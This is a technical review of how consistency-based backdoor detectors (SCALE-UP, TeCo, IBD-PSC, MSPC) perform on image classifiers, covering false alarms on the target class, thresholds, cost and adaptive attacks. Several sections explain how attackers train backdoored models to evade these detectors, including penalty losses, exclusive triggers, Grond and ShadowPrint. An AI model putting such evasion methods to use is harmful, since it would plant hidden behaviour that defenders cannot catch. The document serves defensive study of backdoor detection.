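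Moderate brightening might defeat the trigger because multiplying the pixels by 3 turns many of the even numbers odd, so the branch may switch off and the label may change back. But at high multipliers most pixels reach 255, which gives exactly 10,000, an even number, so the branch could also fire on brightened copies of clean pictures. Their labels would then change while those of triggered pictures stayed the same, which would help SCALE-UP tell the two apart. The outcome therefore depends on how many pixels in each picture reach 255, and a larger test could easily give a different result.

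IBD-PSC might do better, because it does not change the pixels and the added branch bypasses the layers that IBD-PSC enlarges. Nobody has tested this. A defender with white-box access might also notice the extra connection in the model's code, although Ma and colleagues assume that the attacker hides the architecture from the user. Standardising the pixels, a common step before classification, can also disable the trigger. Ma and colleagues' workaround does not work on simple datasets such as MNIST, and they tested it only on CIFAR-10.

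### Failures that only one paper reports

Blend, WaNet and TaCT each defeated SCALE-UP in both re-test papers. SSDT defeated SCALE-UP and IBD-PSC on more than one dataset, but only in *TED++*. The next table lists other low scores that rest on a single experiment, each with its closest comparable result. Scores are from Hou and colleagues unless the table names another source.

| Detector | Attack and dataset | AUROC | Closest comparison |
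|---|---|---|---|
| SCALE-UP | NARCISSUS, CIFAR-10 | 0.673 | TUAP, a related attack: 0.830 (Guo and colleagues) |
| SCALE-UP | Trojan, GTSRB (*TED++*) | 0.215 | CIFAR-10: 0.922 (*TED++*) |
| TeCo | Blend, CIFAR-10 | 0.675 | Same dataset: 0.935 (Liu and colleagues) |
| TeCo | PhysicalBA, CIFAR-10 | 0.748 | ImageNet subset: 0.926 |
| TeCo | BATT, ImageNet subset | 0.690 | CIFAR-10: 0.914 |

Stable predictions on clean pictures, the cause Guo and colleagues suspected on GTSRB, cannot alone explain the AUROC of 0.215 for Trojan, an attack in which the attacker controls the training. If clean and triggered pictures kept their labels under every multiplier, their scores would tie and the AUROC would be 0.5. The lower AUROC means that triggered pictures lost their labels more often than clean ones, so brightening must have broken the trigger.

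TeCo's scores in its original experiments and in the re-test differ most on Blend. On the other four attacks that both papers ran on CIFAR-10, the re-test results were equal or better, with AUROC rising from 0.911 to 0.998 for BadNets and from 0.868 to 0.901 for the steganographic attack. On the ImageNet subset, TeCo detected Blend almost as well in the re-test (0.958) as in the original experiments (0.982). The two teams used slightly different networks on CIFAR-10 and may have used different overlay patterns or strengths, and TeCo would miss a sturdy enough overlay.

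The blind spot could also explain PhysicalBA, because training on shifted and resized triggers should make the trigger sturdier against distortions in general.

Against BATT, the problem was TeCo's threshold. On CIFAR-10, TeCo's score separated triggered pictures from clean ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.914, but its F1 was only 0.673. If half of the test pictures are triggered, a detector that flags every picture has an F1 of 0.667.

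## When do the tests flag clean inputs, and what do they cost?

On CIFAR-10, SCALE-UP flags more than half of the clean pictures in the target class, whichever attack planted the backdoor. IBD-PSC usually flags far fewer, but its rate ranges from 0.2% to 69%. Hou and colleagues measured both detectors on eight backdoored models and counted the clean pictures of the target class separately:

| Attack | SCALE-UP, target class | SCALE-UP, other classes | IBD-PSC, target class | IBD-PSC, other classes |
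|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 72.7% | 29.0% | 0.2% | 1.9% |
| Blend | 54.3% | 19.8% | 18.3% | 2.6% |
| PhysicalBA | 90.6% | 24.0% | 4.1% | 1.5% |
| WaNet | 76.7% | 28.1% | 69.2% | 8.2% |
| ISSBA | 93.9% | 20.7% | 17.2% | 0.6% |
| BATT | 57.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% | 6.9% |
| SRA | 65.6% | 29.3% | 0.5% | 10.1% |
| Adap-Patch | 93.8% | 25.8% | 4.3% | 3.0% |
| Average | 75.7% | 24.4% | 14.3% | 4.4% |

On the CIFAR-10 test set, which has 1,000 pictures in each class, SCALE-UP flags about 30% of clean pictures on average and IBD-PSC about 5%. Under the WaNet attack, IBD-PSC flags 692 of the 1,000 clean pictures in the target class and about 734 of the 9,000 others, so almost half of its false alarms come from the target class.

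AUROC hardly drops when a detector confuses clean images of the target class with triggered ones. Suppose a detector ranks every triggered image above every clean image of the other classes, but cannot tell triggered images from clean ones of the target class. Its AUROC on CIFAR-10 is still 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, and with 200 equally sized classes it is 0.9975.

### Why the target class is the hard case

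SCALE-UP and IBD-PSC flag pictures that keep their predicted label under a disturbance. A clean picture of the target class starts with the same label as a successfully triggered picture, and it passes only if the disturbance pushes it into another class. A clean picture from a different class, such as a ship, passes if its label changes at all, even to the target class. If the disturbance tends to push predictions towards the target class, the detectors will therefore wrongly flag clean pictures of that class more often than clean ships.

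Training may well cause such a drift. At a poisoning rate of 10% on CIFAR-10, the target class has 5,000 poisoned images and about 4,500 clean ones, together 19% of the training set, compared with about 9% for each other class. When an input contains little evidence for any class, the model may then predict the most common label.

However, the target class in these experiments was always class 0, which in CIFAR-10 is aeroplanes. Brightening turns most of a photograph white, and a white picture with a dark shape looks a lot like an aeroplane against the sky. SCALE-UP might therefore flag many clean aeroplanes even if the target class were frogs. Measuring the rate with a different target class, or on a model without a backdoor, would settle this, but Hou and colleagues report neither measurement for SCALE-UP.

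They also ran the version of SCALE-UP that corrects for differences between classes, which should have helped here. Suppose the correction measures how many standard deviations a score lies above the average for clean pictures of the same class. Whatever the distribution, at most half of the clean pictures in a class can score one standard deviation or more above the average. Flagging 94% of them would require a threshold no more than about a quarter of a standard deviation above the average. Either the threshold was very low or the software applied the correction in some other way.

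With IBD-PSC, confidence on clean aeroplane pictures usually does fall, contrary to what the theorem about Gaussian clusters implies. To find out which class gained confidence instead, Hou and colleagues averaged the five enlarged models' outputs on 30 random clean pictures from the target class. The predictions consistently shifted towards one wrong class, such as cats, which the original model classified with less than 90% accuracy, compared with about 94% overall.

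IBD-PSC does not explain this, but another of its tables suggests a possible reason. The ordinary BadNets model already misclassified clean pictures as "cat" more often than as any other class, in 22% of its errors. Enlarging the parameters may exaggerate the mistakes the model already tends to make. That would explain the low false positive rates under BadNets and BATT, but not the 69% under WaNet. The WaNet result also makes the paper's conclusion that the detector works whether or not a clean picture belongs to the target class too strong.

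Attacks that poison only pictures of the target class may cause a similar problem. In the later *RPP* experiments with the least imbalance between classes, IBD-PSC flagged 24.7% of clean pictures under NARCISSUS, an attack of this kind, and between 4.5% and 10.4% under the other nine attacks. The paper's figures do not separate the target class from the rest, so this evidence is only suggestive.

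### Pictures and datasets that hardly react

Brightening leaves black and white pixels unchanged, so a scanned page of text has an SPC of exactly 1. SCALE-UP flags it at any usable threshold, even if the model has no backdoor. TeCo and IBD-PSC don't have this weakness, because TeCo's noise and blur change the page and IBD-PSC alters the model instead of the image.

On easy datasets such as MNIST and GTSRB, Guo and colleagues suspect that models overfit the clean pictures too, which would keep their predictions stable. IBD-PSC shows a weaker form of the same effect. Hou and colleagues trained five models without a backdoor on each dataset and counted the clean pictures that IBD-PSC flagged:

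| Dataset | False positive rate over five clean models |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.1% to 3.0% |
| GTSRB | 6.1% to 7.0% |
| ImageNet subset | 0.3% to 0.4% |

They also blame overfitting for the higher rate on GTSRB and argue that real datasets are usually closer to ImageNet. That is reasonable for general photographs, but traffic signs are a real application, and the first backdoor demonstration attacked a traffic-sign detector.

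IBD-PSC probably handles easy datasets better than SCALE-UP because its layer search adapts the strength of the disturbance. The first enlarged model classifies fewer than 40% of the clean pictures correctly, and a picture can exceed the threshold of 0.9 only if it keeps its label in that model. So at most about 40% of clean pictures can be falsely flagged, plus any that the original model had already misclassified. SCALE-UP uses the same multipliers for every dataset, and its false alarms have no such limit.

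A model's predictions can also be more stable for some classes than for others, and unequal class sizes can widen this difference. In the *RPP* experiments, SCALE-UP flagged 19% of clean images under BadNets when the imbalance parameter was at its lowest setting and 84% when it was 10.

### Setting the threshold

SCALE-UP leaves the threshold to the defender and recommends no value. IBD-PSC fixes its threshold at 0.9 and uses its 100 labelled clean images only to choose the layers. TeCo suggests a threshold of 1, which classified about 79% of images correctly on average.

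TeCo's average false positive rate was between 3% and 17%, depending on the dataset and model, at the threshold that gave the best F1 for each attack. A defender cannot know this threshold. The rate was 5% or less on Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet200, and highest on CIFAR-10.

A threshold that suits one backdoored model may not suit another. When Liu and colleagues reused TeCo's BadNets threshold on CIFAR-10 models with other backdoors, the error rates differed a lot from one backdoor to the next:

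| Backdoor in the model | Clean pictures flagged | Triggered pictures missed |
|---|---|---|
| Blend | 10.2% | 0.3% |
| LF | 11.6% | 1.1% |
| LIRA | 11.8% | 1.2% |
| SSBA | 16.4% | 14.0% |
| WaNet | 19.9% | 8.3% |
| Input-aware | 21.0% | 5.3% |

The false positive rate doubles from the first row to the last, although the clean images are of the same kind. The scores of clean images therefore vary from model to model.

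Such a shift does not change AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. If the clean pictures score 0.4, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.1 on TeCo and the triggered ones score 1.6 and 2.0, the AUROC is 1, but a threshold of 1 still flags a quarter of the clean pictures. Hou and colleagues saw this when they tested TeCo against WaNet with a poisoning rate of 0.5%. The AUROC was 1.000 and TeCo caught every triggered picture, but it also flagged 15.6% of the clean ones. A higher threshold would have removed nearly all of these false alarms while missing almost no triggered pictures.

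F1 depends on the threshold, but two sets of results in the IBD-PSC paper are inconsistent. With equal numbers of clean and triggered images, a detector that flags 33% of the clean ones, as SCALE-UP does under BadNets, can reach an F1 of at most 0.86, but SCALE-UP's F1 in the main results is 0.913. Given its false positive rates under WaNet, IBD-PSC can reach at most 0.93, but its reported F1 is 0.956. If the main test left out clean images of the target class, the WaNet figure would be possible. The SCALE-UP figure would still be too high, so the main test probably used a different threshold or a different mix of images.

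A defender who has clean pictures can use them to set the threshold instead of guessing it. If the defender scores 100 clean pictures and sets the threshold so that five score above it, the expected false positive rate is about 5%, but with so few pictures the true rate could easily be anywhere from 2% to 10%. This estimate also depends on the clean pictures resembling those the model receives in use.

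Calibration also needs a finely graded score. In the *IDEA* experiments on software agents, SCALE-UP could not flag anything after calibration. The same calibration worked for STRIP, whose score is continuous. In the best case, STRIP caught 94% of triggered steps and flagged 1.1% of clean ones, against a target of 1%.

A single threshold controls the average false positive rate over all classes, but the rate for one class can still be very high. The defender could set a separate threshold for each class, which needs clean pictures from every class, but only the target class's threshold decides whether the detector catches a triggered picture. If 69% of clean aeroplanes have a PSC above 0.9, a threshold that only 5% of them exceed must be much closer to 1, and some triggered pictures may fall below it. The most informative number would therefore be an AUROC that compares triggered pictures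 only with clean pictures of the target class, which none of the three original papers reports.

### Queries, time and memory

| | SCALE-UP | TeCo | IBD-PSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra predictions per picture | 5 | Up to 75 | 5 |
| Other work per picture | Multiply the pixels | Create up to 75 distorted copies | None |
| Work once per model | None, or score the clean pictures of each class | None | Search for the layers to enlarge |
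| Clean pictures for the score | None, or 100 per class | None | 100, with labels |

SCALE-UP's slowdown of about 5% is a best case. Guo and colleagues measured it on CIFAR-10 with one Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti graphics card, averaged over 1,000 runs. They tested one picture at a time and sent all its copies to the model in one batch. A single 32-by-32-pixel picture leaves most of the card idle, so the copies take hardly any extra time. A busy service that already fills its batches would need nearly six times as much computing, and someone who pays per query would pay for six predictions instead of one.

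Liu and colleagues identify the overhead of using many corruptions as TeCo's main limitation. TeCo stops testing a corruption type as soon as the label changes, so it often needs fewer than 75 queries, but an image whose label never changes needs all 75. The invented clean ship image in the explanation of TeCo needs 16 of 25 possible queries. Stopping early requires waiting for answers before sending more queries, so the defender must choose between sending fewer queries and sending them all in one large batch.

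Using only the mildest severity reduces the number of queries to 15. With convolutional networks, this should lose almost no accuracy on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, but more on CIFAR-100.

IBD-PSC runs the picture through five enlarged models as well as the original. Hou and colleagues describe the cost with a simple relation:

$$M_d \cdot T_d = n \cdot M_s \cdot T_s$$

Here $M_s$ and $T_s$ are the memory for loading the model and the time for a normal prediction, $M_d$ and $T_d$ are the same quantities with the detector, and $n$ is the number of enlarged models. With $n = 5$, the defender can load all the models at once, using five times the memory and no extra time, or run them one after another, taking five times as long. The relation leaves out the original model's prediction, so the true factor is closer to six.

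IBD-PSC's finding that the extra time is negligible relies on preparing the enlarged models in advance and running them simultaneously on different machines. The timing therefore measures how long a user waits and doesn't count the extra hardware. The experiments ran on a server with two Nvidia RTX 3090 cards.

Storage is a smaller problem, since the defender saves only one copy of the model. Memory use could also be much lower than the relation implies, because the five models differ only in the scales and shifts of their normalisation layers. In a ResNet-18 these are about 9,600 of 11 million parameters, so the models could share all the others.

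The defender can also avoid some of the computing. If the search stops at ten layers, the five models enlarge the last 10 to 14 of the twenty normalisation layers. The first six are then the same in every model, so the defender needs to compute that part only once per picture. The search takes ten passes over the 100 clean pictures in this case, or 1,000 predictions, and the defender runs it once for each model being defended.

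## Can an attacker who knows the test defeat it?

An attacker who trains the model with the detector in mind can defeat either SCALE-UP or TeCo. The attack that defeated SCALE-UP produced a fragile trigger, but the one that defeated TeCo on CIFAR-10 had little downside for the attacker. IBD-PSC withstood most of the attacks that Hou and colleagues designed against it, although two papers from 2025 report attacks that evade it.

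Researchers call an attack adaptive if its designer knows the detector. In the adaptive attacks in the three detector papers, the attacker adds a training loss term that penalises the reaction the detector measures. The attacker wants AUROC to fall to about 0.5 while clean accuracy and the attack success rate stay high. When such an attack fails, it is only weak evidence that the detector is robust, because the same people built both the detector and the attack, and a more determined attacker might do better.

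### SCALE-UP

Guo and colleagues trained a BadNets model on CIFAR-10 with a penalty for assigning brightened triggered pictures to the target class. SCALE-UP's AUROC on this model was 0.467, compared with 0.971 for ordinary BadNets in their main experiments. Brightening changed the predictions on triggered pictures about as often as on clean ones, so the score could not distinguish them.

Evading the test made the trigger fragile. Small random noise sharply reduced the adaptive attack's success rate but had little effect on ordinary BadNets. Guo and colleagues speculate that the penalty limits how well the model generalises from the triggered training pictures. An ordinary backdoored model can respond to the patch at any brightness, but the adaptive one must respond only at the original brightness. It therefore probably learns the patch's pixel values more exactly, and noise changes those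 values.

Guo and colleagues conclude that a defender can easily stop this attack with small amounts of noise, but they call magnitudes below 0.3 small. If these are standard deviations on a scale from 0 to 1, then 0.3 is about 76 of the 255 brightness levels. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, noise of 20 levels ruined clean accuracy, while noise of 5 levels reduced it only a little. The defense therefore keeps clean accuracy high only if noise of about 5 levels is enough to disable the trigger.

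The defender could also pick multipliers that the attacker did not train against. This probably offers little protection, since a model that ignores the patch at 5 and 7 times its brightness is likely to ignore it at 6 times too.

### TeCo

Liu and colleagues penalised the model for reacting to a corruption differently with the trigger than without it. They applied the penalty to three attacks on CIFAR-10, with three weights. Each cell gives TeCo's AUROC, then clean accuracy, then the attack success rate.

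| Attack | No penalty | Weight 0.001 | Weight 0.0001 | Weight 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.911 / 91.5% / 95.0% | 0.576 / 51.1% / 73.9% | 0.657 / 79.8% / 37.2% | 0.675 / 85.5% / 30.0% |
| LF | 0.939 / 92.9% / 98.9% | 0.859 / 80.2% / 94.4% | 0.922 / 88.6% / 95.0% | 0.867 / 89.6% / 94.8% |
| SSBA | 0.868 / 92.7% / 97.2% | 0.713 / 71.3% / 91.8% | 0.648 / 89.3% / 91.6% | 0.591 / 89.8% / 91.7% |

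For BadNets, the attacker gains nothing, because even at the lightest penalty the trigger works on only 30% of pictures. That failure alone may explain the low reported AUROC of 0.675. If TeCo ranked the successful 30% as well as before (an AUROC of 0.911) and the other 70% at chance, the overall AUROC would be 0.3 × 0.911 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.62, which is even lower. The low-frequency attack kept its success rate but barely evaded detection.

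SSBA is different. At the lightest penalty, the attacker loses about 3 points of clean accuracy and 5 points of attack success, and TeCo's AUROC drops to 0.591. The same calculation for SSBA gives 0.84, so failed triggers cannot explain the drop. Even at the best threshold, TeCo classified only 68.5% of pictures correctly, and accepting every picture would probably have given about 53%. (The paper labels the 68.5% an F1 score, but its F1 and accuracy are identical where it gives both for the adaptive attack.)

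Liu and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks avoid TeCo "to some degree" but sacrifice attack performance. That is true of BadNets but too strong for SSBA, because a user who downloads a model with 89.8% accuracy has no reason to suspect that it could have reached 92.7%.

The SSBA result did not carry over to other datasets. With the penalty weight that had worked best on CIFAR-10, TeCo's AUROC fell only from 0.943 for ordinary SSBA to 0.910 on GTSRB, and from 0.968 to 0.914 on CIFAR-100. Liu and colleagues therefore call the attack unstable, but a real attacker would tune the weight for each dataset.

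The SSBA row is also odd because TeCo did worse as the penalty became lighter. A heavy penalty may disturb the model's responses to clean pictures as well, or the results may vary between training runs.

Liu and colleagues mapped the features of the adaptive SSBA model to see what the penalty changed. The triggered pictures had moved from the edge of the map to its centre, where they were about equally far from the clean pictures of every class. Pictures there are probably close to several class boundaries, so almost any corruption could change their labels at a low severity. The fifteen recorded severities would then be similar, so TeCo's score would be low.

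This might also explain why SSBA could evade detection more easily than BadNets. SSBA's faint pattern is already easy to disturb, so the model needs to change little for triggered images to react to disturbance like ordinary ones. With BadNets, the penalty has to make the sturdy patch easier to disturb without destroying the trigger.

### IBD-PSC

Hou and colleagues tried two main adaptive attacks on CIFAR-10. The first leaves triggered pictures alone and trains the model to keep classifying clean pictures correctly when its parameters are enlarged. Clean pictures should then look as stable as triggered ones. A weight $\alpha$ balances the ordinary backdoor loss against the new term:

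$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{backdoor}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{evasion}}$$

The cells again give AUROC, clean accuracy and attack success rate.

| Attack | $\alpha$ = 0.2 | $\alpha$ = 0.5 | $\alpha$ = 0.9 | $\alpha$ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.992 / 77.5% / 99.2% | 0.986 / 85.8% / 98.5% | 0.995 / 88.1% / 99.5% | 0.996 / 89.1% / 99.6% |
| WaNet | 0.947 / 90.6% / 94.8% | 0.956 / 89.1% / 97.7% | 0.931 / 87.7% / 93.5% | 0.819 / 87.9% / 81.3% |
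| BATT | 0.986 / 85.1% / 98.6% | 0.994 / 84.6% / 99.4% | 0.982 / 84.0% / 98.3% | 0.979 / 83.1% / 98.1% |

The lowest AUROC is 0.819, for WaNet at $\alpha$ = 0.99. The formula gives the evasion term only 1% of the weight in the loss there, so the term is unlikely to have caused the drop. The attack is also weak, because its trigger worked on only 81.3% of pictures, down from 99.7% for ordinary WaNet, and IBD-PSC still detects it fairly well.

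The AUROC values may be wrong. In eleven of the twelve cells, the AUROC is within 0.006 of the attack success rate, and the two should not agree so closely. If a detector ranked every successful triggered picture above every clean one and did no better than chance on the triggered pictures where the attack failed, the AUROC at a success rate of 81.3% would be about 0.91. The simplest explanation is that some of the figures come from the wrong column, in which case the table is weak evidence about detection.

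The adaptive models all had lower clean accuracy than a model without a backdoor, which reached 94.4%, with drops of between 4 and 17 points.

Hou and colleagues attribute IBD-PSC's robustness to its search for which layers to enlarge. On an ordinary backdoored model, the search stopped at the last ten normalisation layers. The adaptive model still classified enough clean pictures correctly after that much enlargement, so the search continued to fifteen and the detector used layers that the attacker had not trained against.

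The paper describes this as the worst case, in which the attacker knows the whole defence. But such an attacker would expect the search to adapt its choice of layers, and the attacker in this test trained against a fixed choice. The search also has little room to go further, because when it stops at fifteen, the five altered models enlarge the last 15 to 19 of twenty layers. Enlarging all twenty had made IBD-PSC fail against Blend, Adap-Patch and the label-consistent attack, none of which was among the three attacks in the adaptive test. Those attacks might therefore benefit most from a longer search, but Hou and colleagues did not try it.

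The second attack trains the enlarged model to be less confident about triggered pictures, with a target of 0.8 for the attacker's class instead of 1. That would put their average confidence below the detector's threshold of 0.9. Hou and colleagues tested three weights for this term:

| Attack | Lightest weight: AUROC / clean accuracy / success | Heaviest weight: AUROC / clean accuracy / success |
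|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.877 / 83.2% / 88.7% | not reported / 10.1% / 99.7% |
| WaNet | 0.999 / 90.9% / 99.9% | 0.887 / 85.2% / 89.1% |
| BATT | 0.996 / 74.5% / 99.7% | not reported / 46.3% / 99.4% |

The heaviest weight ruined the BadNets and BATT models, since 10.1% accuracy on ten classes is what a model gets by giving the same answer to everything. WaNet was damaged less, but IBD-PSC still detected it with an AUROC of 0.887. In every case with a reported result, F1 at the fixed threshold was at least 0.861, so most triggered pictures still scored above 0.9 despite the training.

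Hou and colleagues also found that these models' errors revealed the attack. The adaptive BadNets model assigned 99.6% of the clean images it misclassified to the target class, compared with 14.7% for the ordinary BadNets model. Hou and colleagues suggest that the softer training labels lead the model to associate ordinary image features, as well as the trigger, with the target class.

IBD-PSC briefly reports two more variants. Training the enlarged model to give triggered pictures their true labels prevented the model from learning the backdoor at all. Training it to give them some other wrong class cut clean accuracy by more than 30%, even when this objective had a very small weight in the loss.

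The first variant has the same aim as the attack that defeated SCALE-UP, which also trained the model to ignore the trigger under the detector's perturbation. The difference may be that a brightened picture is a new input, so a network can learn to treat it differently from the original. The enlarged model is the original with some weights multiplied by 1.5, so the same weights would have to respond to the trigger at their normal size and ignore it when some of them are enlarged.

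### Poisoning fewer pictures

An attacker can also poison a smaller share of the training data, hoping the model will learn the trigger too weakly for its predictions to look unusually stable. Someone who supplies data but does not control the training can do this without knowing the detector's details.

Lowering the poisoning rate has not helped attackers much so far. At a rate of 0.4%, SCALE-UP still detected the triggered images on which the attack succeeded. Hou and colleagues tested IBD-PSC on CIFAR-10 at rates from 2% to 10% and report an AUROC above 0.98 and an F1 above 0.95. Their more detailed results are slightly lower, with an AUROC of 0.966 for WaNet at 2% and an F1 of 0.912 for BadNets at 4%.

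On the ImageNet subset, reducing the rate destroyed WaNet before it hid the trigger:

| WaNet poisoning rate | Attack success rate | IBD-PSC's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.4% | not reported |
| 4% | 18.2% | 0.944 |
| 6% | 78.6% | 1.000 |
| 8% | 81.8% | 0.986 |
| 10% | 96.7% | 0.967 |

BadNets and BATT still succeeded on more than 95% of pictures at a rate of 2%, and IBD-PSC's AUROC against them was at least 0.991 at every rate. An attacker with an easily learned trigger can therefore use a low rate, but such triggers are also the easiest to detect.

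The other two detectors had more trouble in a few cases. SCALE-UP was already weak against WaNet on CIFAR-10 at higher poisoning rates, and its AUROC fell to 0.467 at 1%, where the trigger worked on 28.6% of pictures. TeCo's AUROC against BATT fell from 0.914 at 10% to 0.803 at 2%, but against WaNet it rose from 0.923 to 0.992. The effect of a lower rate varies by trigger, and results at neighbouring rates often differ enough to suggest random variation.

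### Triggers that work only when they are exact

Consistency tests benefit from the fact that a trigger usually works even after it has changed a little. An attacker could try to remove this tolerance. Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *BELT*, call the property backdoor exclusivity: a backdoor is exclusive if only the exact trigger activates it. They measure it as

$$\mathrm{Excl} = 1-\left(\frac{\lVert\delta_{\max}\rVert}{\lVert\delta_b\rVert}\right)^{(t_{\max}-t_{\min})\sqrt N}$$

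Here $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest change to the trigger that still activates the backdoor, and $\delta_b$ is the largest change that the range of pixel values allows. $N$ is the number of values in the trigger, and $t_{\min}$ and $t_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest values they can take. Exclusivity ranges from 0, where even the most distorted version of the trigger activates the backdoor, to 1, where no altered version does. $\delta_{\max}$ is too hard to compute exactly, so an optimisation procedure estimates it.

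BELT trains the model to respond to the original trigger but not to altered versions of it. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, this raised exclusivity from 0% to 84.6% when the attacker controlled only the data, and to 87.1% when the attacker also controlled the training. The attack success rate stayed at almost 100%, and clean accuracy did not fall. Exclusivity rose less for Blend, from 1% to between 16% and 20%, and hardly changed for ISSBA, which started at 22%.

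The exclusivity formula makes the difference between the two attacks look larger than it is. Ordinary BadNets tolerated a change of length 7.76, which must be about the maximum, since its exclusivity was 0. The stronger BELT version tolerated 6.36, or 82% of that. The patch has 6 by 6 pixels and three colours, so $N$ is 108 and the exponent is about 10.4. Raising 0.82 to that power gives about 0.13, which makes the exclusivity 87%. A trigger with 87% exclusivity can therefore still work after a very large change, if the change is in a direction the model tolerates.

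BELT reduced or defeated detection by all seven defences that Qiu and colleagues tried. The AUROC of one, a classifier trained to recognise backdoored models, fell from 0.956 to 0.758. Of the seven, STRIP is the most similar to the detectors discussed here. After BELT was applied to the model, STRIP's scores for 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered pictures overlapped heavily. STRIP overlays another picture on the input, which alters the trigger, and the model no longer responds to the altered version.

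Qiu and colleagues did not test SCALE-UP, TeCo or IBD-PSC, and it isn't clear how well they would work against BELT. SCALE-UP changes a coloured patch drastically, so a BELT model might no longer respond to it. IBD-PSC leaves the patch intact, which should help unless the model now responds to it less strongly. Noise remains useful for detection. When Qiu and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, or about 13 brightness levels, clean accuracy fell from 94.9% to 69.8%, while the attack success rate fell only from 100% to 90.5%. Triggered predictions were therefore much more robust to noise than clean ones, unlike in the adaptive attack on SCALE-UP.

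*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) raises the question of whether any trigger can be fully exclusive. It reports that other patterns can activate the same backdoor by pushing the model's internal features into the region that leads to the target class. These patterns kept working even after a defence had reduced the original trigger's success to chance. They are optimised separately for each picture and model, so they differ from the slightly damaged triggers that BELT suppresses. The existence of such patterns helps a defender who searches a whole model for a backdoor, but it doesn't help a consistency test, which checks only the individual picture it is given.

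### One attack against several tests

The SSDT attack defeats both SCALE-UP and IBD-PSC, although its designers did not target either. Two papers from 2025 report that their own attacks also evade both.

*Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) introduces Grond, an attack that aims to make a backdoor inconspicuous in both the picture and the model's parameters. SCALE-UP and IBD-PSC could not detect pictures with Grond's trigger. Both detected three older attacks in the same experiment, which shows that the detectors were working.

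*Poison in the Well* (2025) presents ShadowPrint, an attack that manipulates the features inside the model. The paper reports very low detection rates for SCALE-UP, IBD-PSC and Beatrix, a detector that examines a network's internal activations. These rates are hard to interpret because the paper gives them as "as low as 0.05" in one place and below 0.12% in another, so the lowest could be 5% or 0.05%. A detection rate also means little without the false positive rate, since a detector with too strict a threshold misses almost everything, whatever the attack.

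Both attacks removed the difference in stability under perturbations of the image and of the model's parameters. So a defender cannot assume that IBD-PSC will catch whatever SCALE-UP misses. Neither comparison includes TeCo, so it is unknown whether a single attack can defeat all three.

Running several tests together would still make some attacks harder. The model that evaded SCALE-UP was sensitive to noise, so a check for labels that change under mild noise might have caught it. Combining tests can also cause more false alarms, because two tests that each flag 5% of clean pictures can together flag up to 10%. An attacker who expects both tests can train against both, and none of the three detector papers tested such an attack.

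## Does the idea work on training data, object detectors and image generators?

The idea works in all three settings and in models that match pictures with text, but the direction of the effect can change. On training data and in image-text models, triggered inputs react less than clean ones, as they do for SCALE-UP and IBD-PSC. In object detectors, some triggers make predictions steadier and others less steady. In image generators, triggered prompts usually react more than clean ones.

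### Training data: brightening only the trigger

A defender with a suspicious dataset can train a classifier on it, score every training picture and discard those that look triggered. This defender has all the poisoned pictures at once, so they can look for what the pictures have in common.

Pal, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled*, used this advantage to build a detector called MSPC (mask-aware SPC). They first scored training pictures with ordinary SPC, using multipliers from 2 to 12, and examined the mistakes. Some triggers disappeared through clipping or merged with a background that had turned white. Many clean pictures kept their label because the main object was dark enough to keep its shape at high multipliers.

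MSPC hides most of the picture before brightening it. The defender subtracts a small constant $\tau$ from every pixel, multiplies by a mask $m$ that is close to 0 outside the trigger, and then brightens the result:

$$x^m=(x-\tau)\odot m,\qquad \mathrm{MSPC}(x)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{n\in S}\begin{cases}+1 & \text{if } C(n\cdot x^m)=C(x)\\ -1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Subtracting $\tau$ before multiplying delays clipping. For example, a trigger pixel of 0.15 exceeds the maximum of 1 when multiplied by 7, but reaches only 0.70 if $\tau$ = 0.05 is subtracted first.

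The defender doesn't know the trigger, so the method has to find the mask. It alternates between two steps:

1. With the current mask, mark every picture with a positive score as a suspect.
2. With the current suspects, adjust the mask so that the model's output on their masked, brightened copies stays close to its output on the originals. A penalty keeps the mask small.

The threshold of 0 needs no tuning, which was one of the goals. It is a majority vote, because with eleven multipliers the score is positive when at least six copies keep their label.

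Pal and colleagues tested MSPC on ResNet-18 models, mostly at a poisoning rate of 10%. The table gives AUROC on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | SPC | MSPC | STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.832 | 0.951 | 1.000 |
| Blend | 0.503 | 0.953 | 0.996 |
| Label-consistent | 0.925 | 0.954 | 0.989 |
| TUAP | 0.813 | 0.928 | 0.986 |
| Trojan | 0.769 | 0.955 | 0.995 |
| WaNet | 0.726 | 0.933 | 0.896 |
| DFST | 0.352 | 0.575 | 0.768 |
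| Adap-Blend, 0.3% poisoned | 0.331 | 0.905 | 0.138 |

The mask improves on plain SPC in every case, most of all against the two overlay attacks, Adap-Blend and Blend. STRIP does better than MSPC on six of the eight attacks, but it needs clean images and MSPC does not. MSPC fails on DFST, which Pal and colleagues describe as an attack in the model's deep feature space.

### Does MSPC discard the whole target class?

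Four of the CIFAR-10 scores for MSPC lie between 0.951 and 0.955. That is close to the 0.95 of a detector whose only fault is confusing triggered pictures with clean ones of the target class. The false positive rates fit the same explanation:

| Dataset | Share of clean pictures in one class | Clean pictures that MSPC flagged | AUROC if the target class is indistinguishable | AUROC for BadNets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
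| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 10.2% to 15.6% | 0.95 | 0.951 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.5% | 0.5% to 0.6% | 0.9975 | 0.998 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | 0.5% | 0.3% to 0.6% | 0.9975 | 0.998 |

The mask is the likely cause. Once it has blacked out most of each picture, all clean pictures become nearly identical inputs, and the model may give them all the target class. Clean pictures that already had that label would then keep it.

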